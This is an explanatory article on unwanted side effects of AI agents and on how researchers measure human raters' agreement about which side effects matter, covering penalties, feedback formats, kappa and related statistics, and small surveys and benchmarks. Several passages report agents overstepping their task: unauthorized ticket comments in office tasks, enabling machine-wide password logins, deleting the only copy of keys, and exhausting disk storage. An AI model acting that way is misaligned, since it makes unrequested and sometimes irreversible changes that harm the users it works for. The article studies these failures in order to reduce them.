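# Disagreement among people about which side effects of an AI agent matter

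## What is a side effect, and how does an agent learn which ones matter?

An AI agent is a program, sometimes controlling a robot, that chooses actions to carry out a task. A side effect is any change the agent causes beyond those its task requires, such as a scuff a delivery robot leaves on a wall or a notification an email assistant sends to people who did not need it. Some side effects are harmless or even welcome, but research on the subject concerns the unwanted ones, and the term usually refers to those. One remedy is a side-effect penalty, a number subtracted from the agent's reward when it causes a side effect. The agent learns the size of the penalty from people's judgements, but people do not always agree.

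Most of this research uses a standard model of step-by-step choice called a Markov decision process. A state describes how things are at one moment, such as which square the robot is on and whether there is a vase there. An action is something the agent can do in that state. An action can have more than one result, since a robot sent forward may slip, so the model gives a probability for each possible next state. The reward is a number assigned to taking a given action in a given state. A policy is a rule that determines which action the agent takes in every state. The goal of planning or training is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward, which is the total reward averaged over what might happen.

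The designers therefore have to express everything they want through the reward. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) gave the example that the field still uses, in which a robot has to move a box across a room and a vase of water stands in its path. If the reward covers only the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over. Because the reward has no term for the vase, even a tiny saving in time is enough reason for a correctly working robot to break it. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) tests a less visible version of the problem. The agent has to get past a box to reach a goal, and the shorter route pushes the box to a place from which the agent cannot move it back. A longer route leaves the agent able to move the box back, but the reward counts only reaching the goal.

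Agents that work in software also cause side effects. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave eleven language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and tickets (records of reported problems). For each task, the researchers listed the changes the user had authorized, and a program compared that list with what the model did. In 12.8% of the runs that reached the goal, the model also made an unauthorized change, such as commenting on an internal ticket when the user had asked only for a reply to a customer. Much of that figure comes from deliberately ambiguous requests, where any change the model made before asking a clarifying question counted as a violation. On the unambiguous tasks, the share was 4.1%. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer, describes a run in which the agent used up all the machine's storage to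 advance the task, risking a crash.

Someone had to decide what counted as authorized. *Task Success Is Not Enough* presents its choice as an explicit default that others can audit, not as the correct boundary for everyone. It also does not grade how bad each violation was.

### Why nobody can write the list in advance

Designers could add a penalty for breaking the vase, but Amodei and colleagues point out that the robot could also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and that designers may not be able to identify and penalize every such disruption.

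*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, by Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, gives several reasons why an agent may lack knowledge of its side effects. Side effects are hard to foresee, and agents end up in places unlike those where their makers tested them. Some effects are also bad only because they go against a particular user's preferences, which differ between individuals and cultures. In South Korea, a robot vacuum cleaner caught the hair of a woman asleep on the floor, a problem that came to light only after the product reached Asia. In Boston, self-driving cars stopped for seagulls that would not move. Users wanted the cars to avoid obstacles, but the cars did not have the information that edging forward would startle the birds. The developers later added it.

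Instead of listing side effects, a designer could penalize change in general. Amodei and colleagues expect side effects to be bad on average, since people have often already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. But change is hard to define. If the penalty grows with the distance between the present state and the starting state, the agent has a reason to resist every change, including those people make. It is better to compare the present state with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, but suddenly doing nothing is not passive for a robot carrying a heavy box. What counts as change also depends on how the designer describes a state. A spinning fan, for example, can count as constant or as constantly changing.

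Even a better-defined general measure can penalize welcome changes along with unwelcome ones. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, raise this objection against penalties that measure departure from a baseline without regard to human preferences. Amodei and colleagues had already made the underlying point: "If everyone likes a side effect, there's no need to avoid it." Their statement covers only side effects that everyone likes. If people's preferences determine which side effects count, the penalty has to be based on those preferences.

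### How side effects differ

The taxonomy that Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar propose sorts side effects by seven properties, of which four matter most for a penalty.

Side effects range from those users can ignore to those that endanger lives. Many probably fall in between. For example, a self-driving car that soaks pedestrians by driving fast through puddles needs correcting, but the problem is too minor to take the car off the road. Learned penalties suit these intermediate cases. For dangerous failures, developers redesign the system and test it again before redeploying it.

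A side effect is reversible if anyone can undo it. Marks on a wall are reversible because the wall can be repainted, even if the robot needs a human to do it, but a broken vase stays broken. A side effect is avoidable if the agent can finish its task without causing it. If every road to the destination has puddles, some splashing is unavoidable, and the remaining choice is how much delay to accept to reduce it. The frequency of a side effect depends on the setting as well as the agent. A robot that dirties rugs when it pushes boxes does so rarely in most buildings but constantly in a heavily carpeted one.

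The remaining properties are whether the effect always follows or only sometimes does, whether the agent can observe it, and whether it stops the agent from finishing. An agent that can observe an effect may still not know that it matters. A robot's camera may register a scratch on the wall while nothing in the robot's model marks a scratch as bad. That information has to come from outside, usually from a person.

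### From a person's feedback to a new policy

Anand, Nwagwu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive querying for reward learning from human feedback*, combine the task and the penalty in one formula:

R(s,a) = w1 × task reward(s,a) + w2 × learned penalty(s,a)

Here s is the state and a is the action. The penalty term is zero or negative, so a "penalty of 5" adds −5 to the reward. The designers choose the weights w1 and w2, which set how much each part counts. Anand and colleagues set both to 1 in their simulations.

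A weighted sum measures side effects in units of the task, and the conversion can be hard to choose, such as how many seconds of delay equal one dirty rug. The 2022 paper by Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein avoids the conversion by ranking the task above avoiding side effects. The agent first works out how well it could do its task, and may then give up a fixed amount of that performance, called the "slack", to reduce side effects. Someone still has to choose the slack, and Saisubramanian and her colleagues note that a user might accept some dirt on the rug if keeping it clean made the job take ten times as long.

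Either way, the agent learns in the same steps: it collects feedback, trains a model to predict the penalty in cases nobody has judged, and plans again with the penalty included. The person who gives the feedback is called a rater, and the rater's verdict on one action in one state is called a severity label. In the work of Anand and colleagues, the label is none, mild or severe.

Raters seldom supply the label directly. They respond in some feedback format, and the software translates the response:

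| Feedback format | What the rater does | Label the software records |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Accepts or rejects an action | Accepted: none. Rejected: severe |
| Approval with a severity note | Accepts an action, or rejects it and grades it | None, mild or severe |
| Correction | Watches the robot and steps in with an acceptable action | The rater's action: none. All other actions in that state: severe |
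| Ranking | Picks the safer of two actions | The pick: none. The other: severe |
| Demonstration | Shows a safe action, which the software compares with the robot's own choice | Match: none. Mismatch: severe |

The translation is rough in places. Suppose a rater thinks that breaking a vase on a carpet is a mild matter. Under plain approval all the rater can do is reject the action, and the software records "severe". In ranking, when both actions are perfectly safe, the one that the rater passes over still goes down as severe. Two people with identical opinions can therefore leave different labels behind, simply because the robot asked them in different ways. (The list of formats is not complete, either. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) also includes numerical ratings, and descriptions in which a person attaches a value to a feature of the situation.)

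One reason not to always ask for the most detailed answer is the effort it takes to give. Anand and colleagues had 30 people use four of the formats to teach a robot arm to deliver objects without hitting fragile things, then rate the workload on a seven-point scale. Approval was rated lowest, at 2.11, and demonstration highest, at 2.62, the only statistically significant difference between any two formats. In simulations from an earlier version of the work, *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024), corrections reduced side effects with the fewest answers but needed constant supervision, while approval needed many more answers. The system that both papers propose therefore switches between formats. It also asks more questions about the kinds of state where its predictions have differed most from the answers it received.

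The labels are then used to train a classifier, a model that assigns one of the three labels to a case based on its features. In the simulated vase world there are two features: whether a vase is present and whether the floor has a carpet. The robot's exact position is not a feature, so a label for one vase on one carpet applies to every vase on every carpet. This allows the classifier to learn from a handful of answers, but it also means the classifier ignores anything people care about that the features omit, such as whose vase it is.

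Finally, the software converts each predicted label into a penalty (0 for none, 5 for mild and 10 for severe) and computes a new policy from the combined reward. Avoiding side effects makes the robot travel farther. In the vase world, an agent with no penalty took an average of 36.0 moves to reach the goal, compared with 54.5 for an agent given the true penalties from the start and 52.7 for one that learned them from simulated feedback.

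### The vase and the detour

In a smaller example, a vase stands on a robot's direct path to its goal, and the robot will break it by going straight on. Going around the vase takes three extra moves, each with a penalty of 1, so the detour adds a penalty of 3. Breaking the vase adds a penalty of 0, 5 or 10, depending on whether the label is none, mild or severe. Both weights equal 1.

The rest of the journey is the same on either route, so the robot's choice depends only on how the penalty on the direct path compares with the 3 for the detour. The robot drives through the vase when the label is "none", because 0 is less than 3, and goes round it when the label is "mild" or "severe".

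The classifier of Anand and colleagues settles on a single label. A model can also keep a probability for each one, and the agent then weighs the expected penalty:

expected penalty = 0 × P(none) + 5 × P(mild) + 10 × P(severe)

The robot detours only when the expected penalty for breaking the vase exceeds 3. If the model gives a 60% probability to "none" and 40% to "mild", the expected penalty is 2 and the robot breaks the vase. If the 40% goes to "severe" instead, the expected penalty is 4 and the robot takes the detour. At 50% "none", 40% "mild" and 10% "severe", the expected penalty is exactly 3 and the two routes tie. The choice also depends on the weights. If the designer halves w2, the weight for "mild", from 5 to 2.5, the robot breaks a vase whose breakage everyone calls mild, even though nobody has changed their mind.

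Different labels can lead the robot to take the same route, depending on the length of the detour. With a detour of 3, the robot goes around the vase if the label is "mild" or "severe" and through it if the label is "none". With a detour of 7, it goes through the vase if the label is "none" or "mild" and around it only if the label is "severe".

This arithmetic starts from a label, and the method of Anand and colleagues assumes that each action in each state has one true label, which "the human" knows and reports accurately. The definition in the 2022 paper by Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein is looser because the penalty depends on a user's tolerance, so one broken vase can carry different penalties for different people. Tolerance did vary among the users whose survey answers Saisubramanian presented in *Challenges and Directions in Avoiding Negative Side Effects*. Suppose two people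 share the house with the robot. One never liked the vase and would label its loss "none", while the other inherited it from a grandmother and would label its loss "severe". The robot would go straight through if it learned from the first label and around if it learned from the second. It can take only one route, which leaves the question of whose label it should learn from.

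## How is agreement between raters measured, and what can cause a low score?

The more often people's labels differ, the more it matters whose labels the agent learns from, and the right response depends on why they differ. Researchers usually summarize how much raters agree with a single number, called an agreement coefficient. This number doesn't show why raters disagree, and it is hard to interpret when one label is rare, as "severe" will be for an agent that seldom does serious damage.

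### Two raters and 100 actions

Suppose Ana and Ben watch a robot take 100 actions and each label every action harmful or harmless. Both label 2 actions harmful. Ana alone labels 3 others harmful, Ben alone labels a different 3 harmful, and both label the other 92 harmless. Their raw agreement, the share of actions they label the same way, is (2 + 92) / 100, or 94%.

Carl could agree with Ana more often than that without watching the robot. If he labeled every action harmless, he would match her on the 95 actions she did not flag. Bland's *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, part of a medical statistics textbook, illustrates the same point with two observers who each match a colleague on 80% of cases, even though one of them answers "no" every time.

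Cohen's kappa corrects for matches that would happen by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two raters would match if each flagged actions at random at their own usual rate. Ana and Ben each flag 5% of actions. By chance they would both flag an action 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time and both pass it 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of the time, which adds up to 90.5%. Their actual agreement is 94%, so kappa is (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.37. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance (as with Carl and Ana), and a negative value means less than chance.

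Now suppose the robot is much clumsier. Ana and Ben both flag 47 actions, both leave another 47 unflagged, and each flags 3 that the other doesn't. They still disagree about 6 actions, but kappa is now 0.88.

| | Harmful actions rare | Harmful actions common |
|---|---|---|
| Both flag / only one flags / neither flags | 2 / 6 / 92 | 47 / 6 / 47 |
| Raw agreement | 94% | 94% |
| Chance agreement | 90.5% | 50% |
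| Cohen's kappa | 0.37 | 0.88 |
| Agreement on "harmful" | 40% | 94% |
| Agreement on "harmless" | 97% | 94% |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.93 | 0.88 |

"Agreement on harmful" is the share of all "harmful" labels that the other rater matched. For example, when harmful actions are rare, two raters, Ana and Ben, might give ten "harmful" labels between them, four of which match, so their agreement on harmful is 40%. The statistician Kilem Gwet designed AC1, an alternative to kappa, to avoid the drop in kappa that can occur when one label is rare.

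### Why rare side effects give low scores

The drop is common and is known as the kappa paradox. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a paper on extracting legal reasoning from court decisions, two sets of scores for one quality matched exactly in 78.6% of cases and never differed by more than one point, yet kappa was −0.11. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.000 for some samples in which one rater, like Carl, used the same label every time.

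Statisticians disagree about whether this is a fault in kappa, and *Measuring agreement among several raters* (2023) sets out both sides. Gwet objects that the formula calculates chance agreement from all the labels, as if raters had assigned each one at random. But Ana and Ben may both pass 92 actions because they can see that those actions are harmless. Helena Kraemer and her colleagues reply that reliable measurement is always difficult when the things measured are nearly all alike.

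The low kappa is a useful warning when the labels will be used to set a side-effect penalty. A robot trained on Ana's labels and one trained on Ben's would each avoid five actions, but only two of those actions would be the same. An AC1 of 0.93 does not show this, because nearly all the agreement it measures is on actions that need no penalty.

It would still be wrong to conclude that Ana and Ben are careless. Bland gives a formula for two raters who are each right with probability q, when a share p of the cases is truly harmful:

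kappa = p(1 − p) / [q(1 − q)/(2q − 1)² + p(1 − p)]

If both raters are right 95% of the time, kappa is 0.81 when half the actions are harmful, 0.45 when 5% are, and 0.14 when 1% are. The raters' skill is the same in all three cases. (The formula assumes that each action has a true label, which is the very thing in doubt when people's values differ.)

Kappa is also unstable when it depends on a few harmful cases. If Ben changes his mind about one action that Ana flagged, their kappa rises from 0.37 to 0.52. When harmful actions are common, 100 actions are enough to measure agreement, and Bland's approximate formula for the margin of error gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.79 to 0.97. When they are rare, the same number of actions gives an interval of −0.12 to 0.86, which is too wide to show much about how well the raters agree.

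Researchers can deal with part of the problem by reporting more than one number. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, describe an earlier proposal to report agreement on "yes" and on "no" separately, as the table above does, although they prefer a different single index. Researchers can also show raters extra harmful actions. This yields more evidence about the cases that matter, but Bland warns that kappa will be higher than in the population the cases came from, so researchers should report how they chose the sample.

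### More raters and finer scales

Cohen's kappa suits two raters who sort the same cases into categories. Side-effect studies often have more raters, each of whom sees only some of the cases, and labels that have an order, such as none, mild and severe. Krippendorff's alpha handles all of this. As *Sparse Probability of Agreement* (2022) sets out, it starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

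Expected disagreement is how much two labels drawn at random from the pool of all labels would differ. Ana and Ben disagree on 6% of the rare-harm actions, and two random labels from their pool of 200 would differ about 9.5% of the time, so alpha is again about 0.37. Changing the coefficient does not remove the effect of rarity, which is why *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement next to both alpha and kappa.

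The researcher also chooses how far apart two labels are. If "none", "mild" and "severe" are treated as categories with no order, every mismatch counts the same. If the researcher treats them as the numbers 0, 5 and 10 and squares the differences, a mismatch between "none" and "severe" counts four times as much as one between "none" and "mild". Two studies with identical labels can therefore have different alphas.

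When raters give numerical scores, researchers often use the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the things rated:

intraclass correlation = item variance / (item variance + rater variance + leftover variance)

Suppose Ana gives a scuffed wall, a dirty rug and a broken vase penalties of 0, 2 and 7, while Ben gives them 2, 4 and 9. The item variance is 13, the rater variance is 2, and no other variance is left over, so the intraclass correlation is 13/15, or 0.87. A "consistency" version omits the rater variance and gives a perfect 1. *Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen, 2019) recommends computing both, because a gap between them shows that some raters score systematically higher than others. Such a difference can change a robot's behavior. If a detour has a penalty of 3, the robot would drive over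 the rug under Ana's penalties and go around it under Ben's.

The intraclass correlation can describe either one person's score or the average over many people, and the average can be very stable even when individual raters disagree a lot. In *Measuring how motivation affects information quality assessment*, one group of 265 people rated the accuracy of six items. The correlation was 0.31 for a single rater and 0.99 for the group's average.

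Cronbach's alpha, unlike Krippendorff's, measures whether scores on a test's questions rise and fall together, as they should if the questions all measure the same trait. Treating Ana's and Ben's penalties as scores on two test questions would give a perfect 1, because Ben's scores are always Ana's plus 2.

### What counts as a good score

Most papers that call their agreement "substantial" are using a table from *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977). The table labels a kappa of 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". Landis and Koch wanted labels for discussing one example, in which two neurologists diagnosed multiple sclerosis, and they called the divisions "clearly arbitrary". In the rare case, the confidence interval for Ana and Ben's kappa runs from "poor" (below zero)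 to "almost perfect".

Conventions for interpreting scores differ between coefficients. A value of 0.7 is "substantial" as a kappa. As a Krippendorff's alpha, it supports only tentative conclusions under a common social science rule that sets the standard at 0.8. As an intraclass correlation, it is "moderate" under the guideline that *Literature review of stroke assessment for upper-extremity physical function* applies.

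For *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications on labelling and interviewed ten researchers who had done it. They found no settled threshold for good agreement, and interviewees who doubted the value of high agreement still pursued it because reviewers expect it. One interviewee's team was labelling gender stereotypes in trial transcripts and switched the unit from single sentences to longer passages, partly to raise agreement. Three repetitions of the same remark then counted as one, although repetition was part of the harm. In side-effect research, merging the labels "mild" and "severe" would also raise raw agreement, but it would lose a distinction the agent needs.

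High agreement also does not show that the labels are right, because raters can share a mistake, as Harvey and her colleagues stress. Raters can disagree without being bad at the task. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) found that board-certified psychiatrists did not reach reliable consensus on whether AI responses were therapeutically appropriate. Yet managers of labelling projects often blame raters for low agreement, according to research that Harvey and her colleagues cite, and some have refused to pay large groups of raters for that reason. New raters will disagree just as much if the instructions caused the disagreement.

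### Four causes of a low score

A low score can come from rating error, missing context, an ambiguous question or value disagreement. The labels may look identical in each case, so to tell the causes apart a researcher has to change something in the study and see whether the labels change:

| Cause | Example with the vase | What to change | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating error | A rater means "severe" but clicks "none" | Ask the same rater again later | The rater corrects the label |
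| Missing context | The description omits that the vase is an heirloom | Add the fact | Labels converge once raters know it |
| Ambiguous question | "How bad is this?" could mean the price or the owner's distress | Write a clearer rubric (the instructions that define each label) | Labels converge under the new wording |
| Value disagreement | Both raters know it is an heirloom, but only one thinks the robot should slow down for it | Let the raters discuss it, then label again | Labels still differ |

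Having raters score the same items twice shows how much disagreement comes from their own inconsistency. In *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022), five raters each scored 60 images a second time. The average correlation between a rater's first and second scores was 0.788, compared with about 0.67 between different raters. Since raters did not fully agree with themselves, some of the disagreement between them was inconsistency rather than a difference of opinion. Researchers can also add questions with an obvious answer to catch inattention. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people judged how similar two chatbot responses were. Some pairs were repeated to check consistency, and others contained identical responses to check attention.

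A rater who misunderstands the task will probably misunderstand it again the next time, so repeat ratings can make that rater look reliable. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, studied a dataset of 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people had rated for safety. They fitted a small set of readable rules to each person's labels and compared these with rules fitted to experts' labels. Some raters had consistently marked a conversation unsafe because the user said something harmful, although the task was to judge only the chatbot's reply. Others marked a reply unsafe when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing. Oesterling and colleagues attributed this second pattern to the instructions, which left unclear whether changing the subject was acceptable.

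*Judgment Sieve* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) tested how added context and discussion affect ratings of the similarity of word pairs and the toxicity of online comments. It measured how unsure individual raters were about each item separately from how much the raters disagreed with one another. For the 10% of items that individuals were most unsure about, extra context reduced that uncertainty by 21.4% for word pairs and 25.7% for comments. For the 10% with the most disagreement, guidelines written after a discussion reduced disagreement by 22.2% for word pairs and 11.2% for comments. But adding context to every item slightly increased disagreement, by 2.06% for word pairs and 3.54% for comments.

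Discussion can fail when raters lack a fact they need, so it makes sense to supply context and fix the rubric before raters discuss their disagreements. Raters should also give their final labels privately, since someone may concede a point in conversation without changing their mind.

Raters can also explain their own disagreements. In *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset on toxic comments, raters reviewed their disagreements and marked each as an error, a subjective difference or a case where both answers were correct. Before the review, their answers matched exactly on 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and counted cases where both answers were correct as agreement, the figure was at least 72% for every question. Most of the remaining disagreements were subjective.

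The mix of causes behind disagreement varies too much to assume in advance. *Different Tastes of Entities* (2024) attributed 10.5% of disagreements over how to label names in English text to rater error, compared with 41.5% in Danish and 67.2% in Bavarian. For preferences between chatbot answers, *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two datasets in which raters disagreed on more than 30% of examples, and fewer than a quarter of those disagreements were due purely to error.

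The hardest causes to tell apart are an ambiguous question and a disagreement about values. Oesterling and colleagues point out that whoever clarifies an instruction often has to make a value judgement. Suppose a new rubric defines "severe" as damage that costs more than $100 to repair. Agreement about the vase will probably rise, because anyone can look up a price. But the designer has decided that sentimental value does not count, and the ratings no longer record that the person who inherited the vase disagrees. One safeguard is to ask raters whether they accept the rubric as well as how they would apply it.

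### When several labels are reasonable

The four causes assume that each rater has one answer in mind. A rater looking at a chipped vase may instead think that "mild" and "severe" are both defensible. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls this rating indeterminacy and traces it to missing context and loosely defined labels. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) had already argued for the word "variation" over "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that two views cannot both hold.

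Most studies make raters pick one label, which hides whether they would also have accepted another. Suppose 50 of 100 raters think "mild" is the only reasonable label for the chipped vase, and the other 50 think the same of "severe". Now suppose instead that all 100 think both labels are reasonable and pick one at random. The labels split about 50–50 in both cases, so no agreement coefficient computed from them can distinguish raters who disagree from raters who all accept both labels. Guerdan and colleagues prove more generally that forced choices reveal which labels raters find reasonable only if the options cover every combination, for example by including a "maybe" that raters must choose whenever both "yes" and "no" would be reasonable.

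Guerdan and colleagues then tested, on 11 rating tasks and eight models, how much the lost information can hurt a developer's choice of a language model to replace human raters. Choosing the model that best matched people's forced choices gave results up to 30% worse than using every label a rater found reasonable in the comparison. On a toxicity task, the best model ranked seventh out of eight under forced choice. The 30% figure is an estimate of how bad the problem can get, because the people in these datasets had given only forced choices. The researchers had to assume how often someone who picked one label would also have accepted the other, and they repeated the analysis over a range of assumptions.

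Asking raters to tick every label they find reasonable takes more effort, but not every rater has to do it for every case. In the experiments, about 100 items with both kinds of answer were enough to correct most of the error. For severity labels, ticking is also simpler than adding a "maybe", because three labels can form seven combinations.

If a rater marks a vase as both mild and severe, someone still has to decide what the robot does, since the two labels can lead it to take different routes. When raters must choose a single label, each rater makes that decision without telling anyone. Guerdan and colleagues would instead leave it to the people who use the ratings, who may prefer to be cautious whenever one reasonable reading calls for it.

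## How far do people agree on which side effects matter?

Few researchers have asked people which side effects they mind, and even fewer have had several people label the same side effects. In the existing studies, people vary widely in what they will tolerate from a robot or a car. For software agents, raters agree moderately on whether an action was harmful or went beyond the task. All the studies are small, and they differ in ways that can change an agreement coefficient even when people's opinions are the same.

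### What people will tolerate from a robot or a car

*Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2021) reports two online surveys, one about a household robot that cleans floors and pushes boxes and one about a self-driving car. The researchers recruited 500 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay, and checked their English and their familiarity with AI. They then invited 300 people, all over 30, because they expected this group to be less likely to game the survey. After they dropped incomplete responses and any that took less than a minute, 180 remained for each survey.

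None of the side effects was dangerous. The robot sprayed water on the wall while cleaning the floor. The car drove fast through potholes, which made the ride bumpy, or braked hard at stop signs, which jolted the passengers.

| Side effect | Respondents who would tolerate it | Chance that two random respondents agree |
|---|---|---|
| Water sprayed on a wall | 76.66% | 64% |
| Bumpy ride | 87.77% | 78% |
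| Hard braking | 57.22% | 51% |

The last column can be calculated from the one before it. Two respondents agree if both would tolerate the side effect or neither would. For hard braking, they agree about half the time, as they would if each answered by tossing a coin.

Respondents also scored their tolerance from 1 to 5. The mean was 3.06 for the robot and 3.17 for the car, but individual scores varied widely. About a third of respondents gave the robot a 1 or a 2, and a quarter gave the car one of those scores. The margins of error that Saisubramanian and Zilberstein give imply a standard deviation (roughly, how far a typical score lies from the mean) of about 1.35 for the robot and 1.14 for the car. An even spread over the five scores would give 1.41, so opinions about the robot were almost that scattered.

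Questions about trust and money also divided people. Just over half (52.22%) said that the robot's side effect would not affect their trust in its abilities, while 34.44% said it might if the problem continued. Asked whether they would put up a protective sheet to keep the water off, 74.45% said yes, and 64.39% of those would pay $10 for the sheet if the manufacturer did not supply it. That is about 48% of all respondents. (Some of the others may have minded the water but thought that the manufacturer should pay.)

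In that paper's simulations, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein nevertheless use the same penalties for everybody, with 2 for a bumpy ride and 5 for driving fast through a deep pothole, which may damage the car.

The surveys measure how much tolerance varies, but they are a poor guide to how often people would agree on individual cases. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for any number of raters, is about 0.08 when calculated from the three shares in the table. That is close to chance, but three cases are far too few to rely on, and all three are mild. Adding clearer cases, such as a ruined carpet and a harmless footprint, would probably raise kappa even if everyone's opinions stayed the same.

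The shares also do not show whether the same people objected each time. If everyone who objected to the bumps also objected to the braking, respondents differ in how strict they are but could still agree that braking is worse. If different people objected, they disagree about which side effect is worse, and making every penalty larger or smaller would not resolve that disagreement.

People can also tolerate a side effect and still mind it. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein conclude that people generally accept mild side effects but want the system to reduce them as much as possible. Someone who would tolerate a jolt might still label it "mild" and want the car to brake earlier if that added only a second to the trip.

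A short paper from the CHI 2021 conference on human–computer interaction and the slides in which Saisubramanian presented the surveys both give 183 respondents instead of 180. The slides describe the same recruitment (500 people, then 300) and the same side effects, so this is probably one dataset with slightly different exclusions rather than a second study that confirms the first. The slides list the tolerance answers as low, medium and high, so the share who "would tolerate" a side effect may combine more than one answer.

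### People judging what software agents did

Studies of software agents come closer to measuring agreement case by case, because several people label the same actions. Researchers usually collect these labels to check an automatic judge rather than to train an agent with a penalty, but raters still have to decide whether an agent did something it should not have done.

Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, studied agents that operate a computer and do something unsafe during an ordinary task. In one case, the user wanted an account with limited access, and the agent turned on password logins for the whole machine. An automatic evaluator flagged 166 runs as harmful, and three researchers checked them using written guidelines, after practising on a first batch and discussing it. For each run they answered four questions in order:

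- Did the harm happen?
- Was it really harmful?
- Was the user's request innocent and realistic?
- Did the agent's reasoning show a plan to take the harmful action, as opposed to a slip such as clicking the wrong button?

All three researchers reached the same overall verdict on 70.5% of the runs, which means that any two of them agreed about 80% of the time. Fleiss' kappa was 0.453. They were unanimous on whether the harm had happened in 94.6% of runs, but on whether it was really harmful in only 81.2%. (A run that failed one question skipped the rest, so the percentages are not strictly comparable.)

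The doubtful cases were mostly minor ones. By majority vote, the researchers rejected 13 of the 42 runs that the evaluator had graded minimal or low in severity, compared with 5 of the 44 it had graded high or critical. These votes show disagreement with the evaluator rather than among the researchers, but they suggest that harmful and harmless side effects are hardest to tell apart when the effects are mild, which is where a learned penalty is most useful.

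Under the guidelines, the researchers also had to work out what a reasonable user would expect, since they were not the user, whereas the Mechanical Turk respondents reported their own tolerance. Two people can agree about what a reasonable user would want while wanting different things themselves, so a kappa for judgements about a reasonable user may overstate how far people agree on what they would tolerate themselves.

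In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked the narrower question of whether a coding agent did something outside the job the user gave it. In one scenario, the user asks for a quick tidy-up of a folder, and an overeager agent also deletes a file that holds the only copy of some passwords and keys. They specified in advance which actions were out of bounds in each scenario, and a program flags any run in which the agent takes one.

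Two annotators then labelled 50 runs and agreed on 44 (Cohen's kappa 0.73). One flagged 15 runs and the other 19, while the program had flagged 25. The annotators could not see each other's labels, but they could see the program's verdict and which forbidden action had triggered it. If both leaned towards that verdict, they would have agreed more often than two people judging independently.

The counts imply that both annotators cleared five of the runs that the program had flagged, so they did not simply copy its verdicts. Qu and colleagues say that people found some forbidden actions defensible in context. They trace the mismatches mainly to one type of scenario, in which the program could flag a run based on an empty record of the files. At least some of the mismatches therefore reflect a fault in the program.

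For *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), three computer science students who had not helped to build the test read 156 short scenarios, each with an instruction, some context and one proposed action. They chose whether the agent should act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. All three agreed on 79 scenarios, two of the three agreed on 70, and each chose a different option on the other 7. Krippendorff's alpha was .437 for the four options. It rose to .543 when Pochampally merged the three options for not acting into one, so some of the disagreement was about why the agent should hold back.

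Twelve pairs of scenarios are especially relevant to side effects because the two versions in each pair differ only in whether the user asked for the action. In one pair, the agent proposes to move a meeting after the user has asked it either to do so or to check the calendar for conflicts and report back. The share of the students' votes for going ahead was 80.6% when the user had asked for the action and fell only to 52.8% when the user had not. Without a request, a majority still favoured acting in 8 of the 12 scenarios, though the vote counts imply that at least five of those majorities were two to one.

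The ten language models that Pochampally tested were much stricter. Their rate of acting fell by 78.3 to 100 percentage points when nobody had asked for the action. The students often disagreed about whether a particular unrequested change was unwelcome or was what a good assistant would do.

The choice of student also affects how well a model appears to do. Claude Sonnet 5 matched one student's labels 25.3 percentage points more often than another's, although the models ranked in much the same order whichever student's labels were used. Using the majority label avoids dependence on one person, but matching it does not prove that a model understands the students' reasons. Pochampally wrote a simple rule that looks for certain words and phrases, such as those that suggest risk. The rule matched the majority label in 69.1% of scenarios, more often than eight of the ten models did, but its answer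 changed in only 9 of 48 pairs of scenarios that differed in one important feature.

### Replacing raters with a fixed rule

The office-task study *Task Success Is Not Enough* avoids disagreement between raters by not using raters for its main results. Its benchmark, SABench, uses a program that checks an agent's changes against a list of authorized ones. The only unlisted change the program always allows is marking a message as read when the agent also did something else with it, such as replying.

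One task called only for a reply to a client, but four of the eleven models also commented on an internal ticket, and the program counted each comment as a violation. The program's design guarantees perfect agreement, because anyone who runs it on the same record gets the same answer.

The share of runs that contain a violation depends on the policy. It is 15.2% under the default policy, 13.3% if the program does not count extra changes to items that the agent already had permission to change, and 7.6% if the program counts only changes that people outside the workspace can see.

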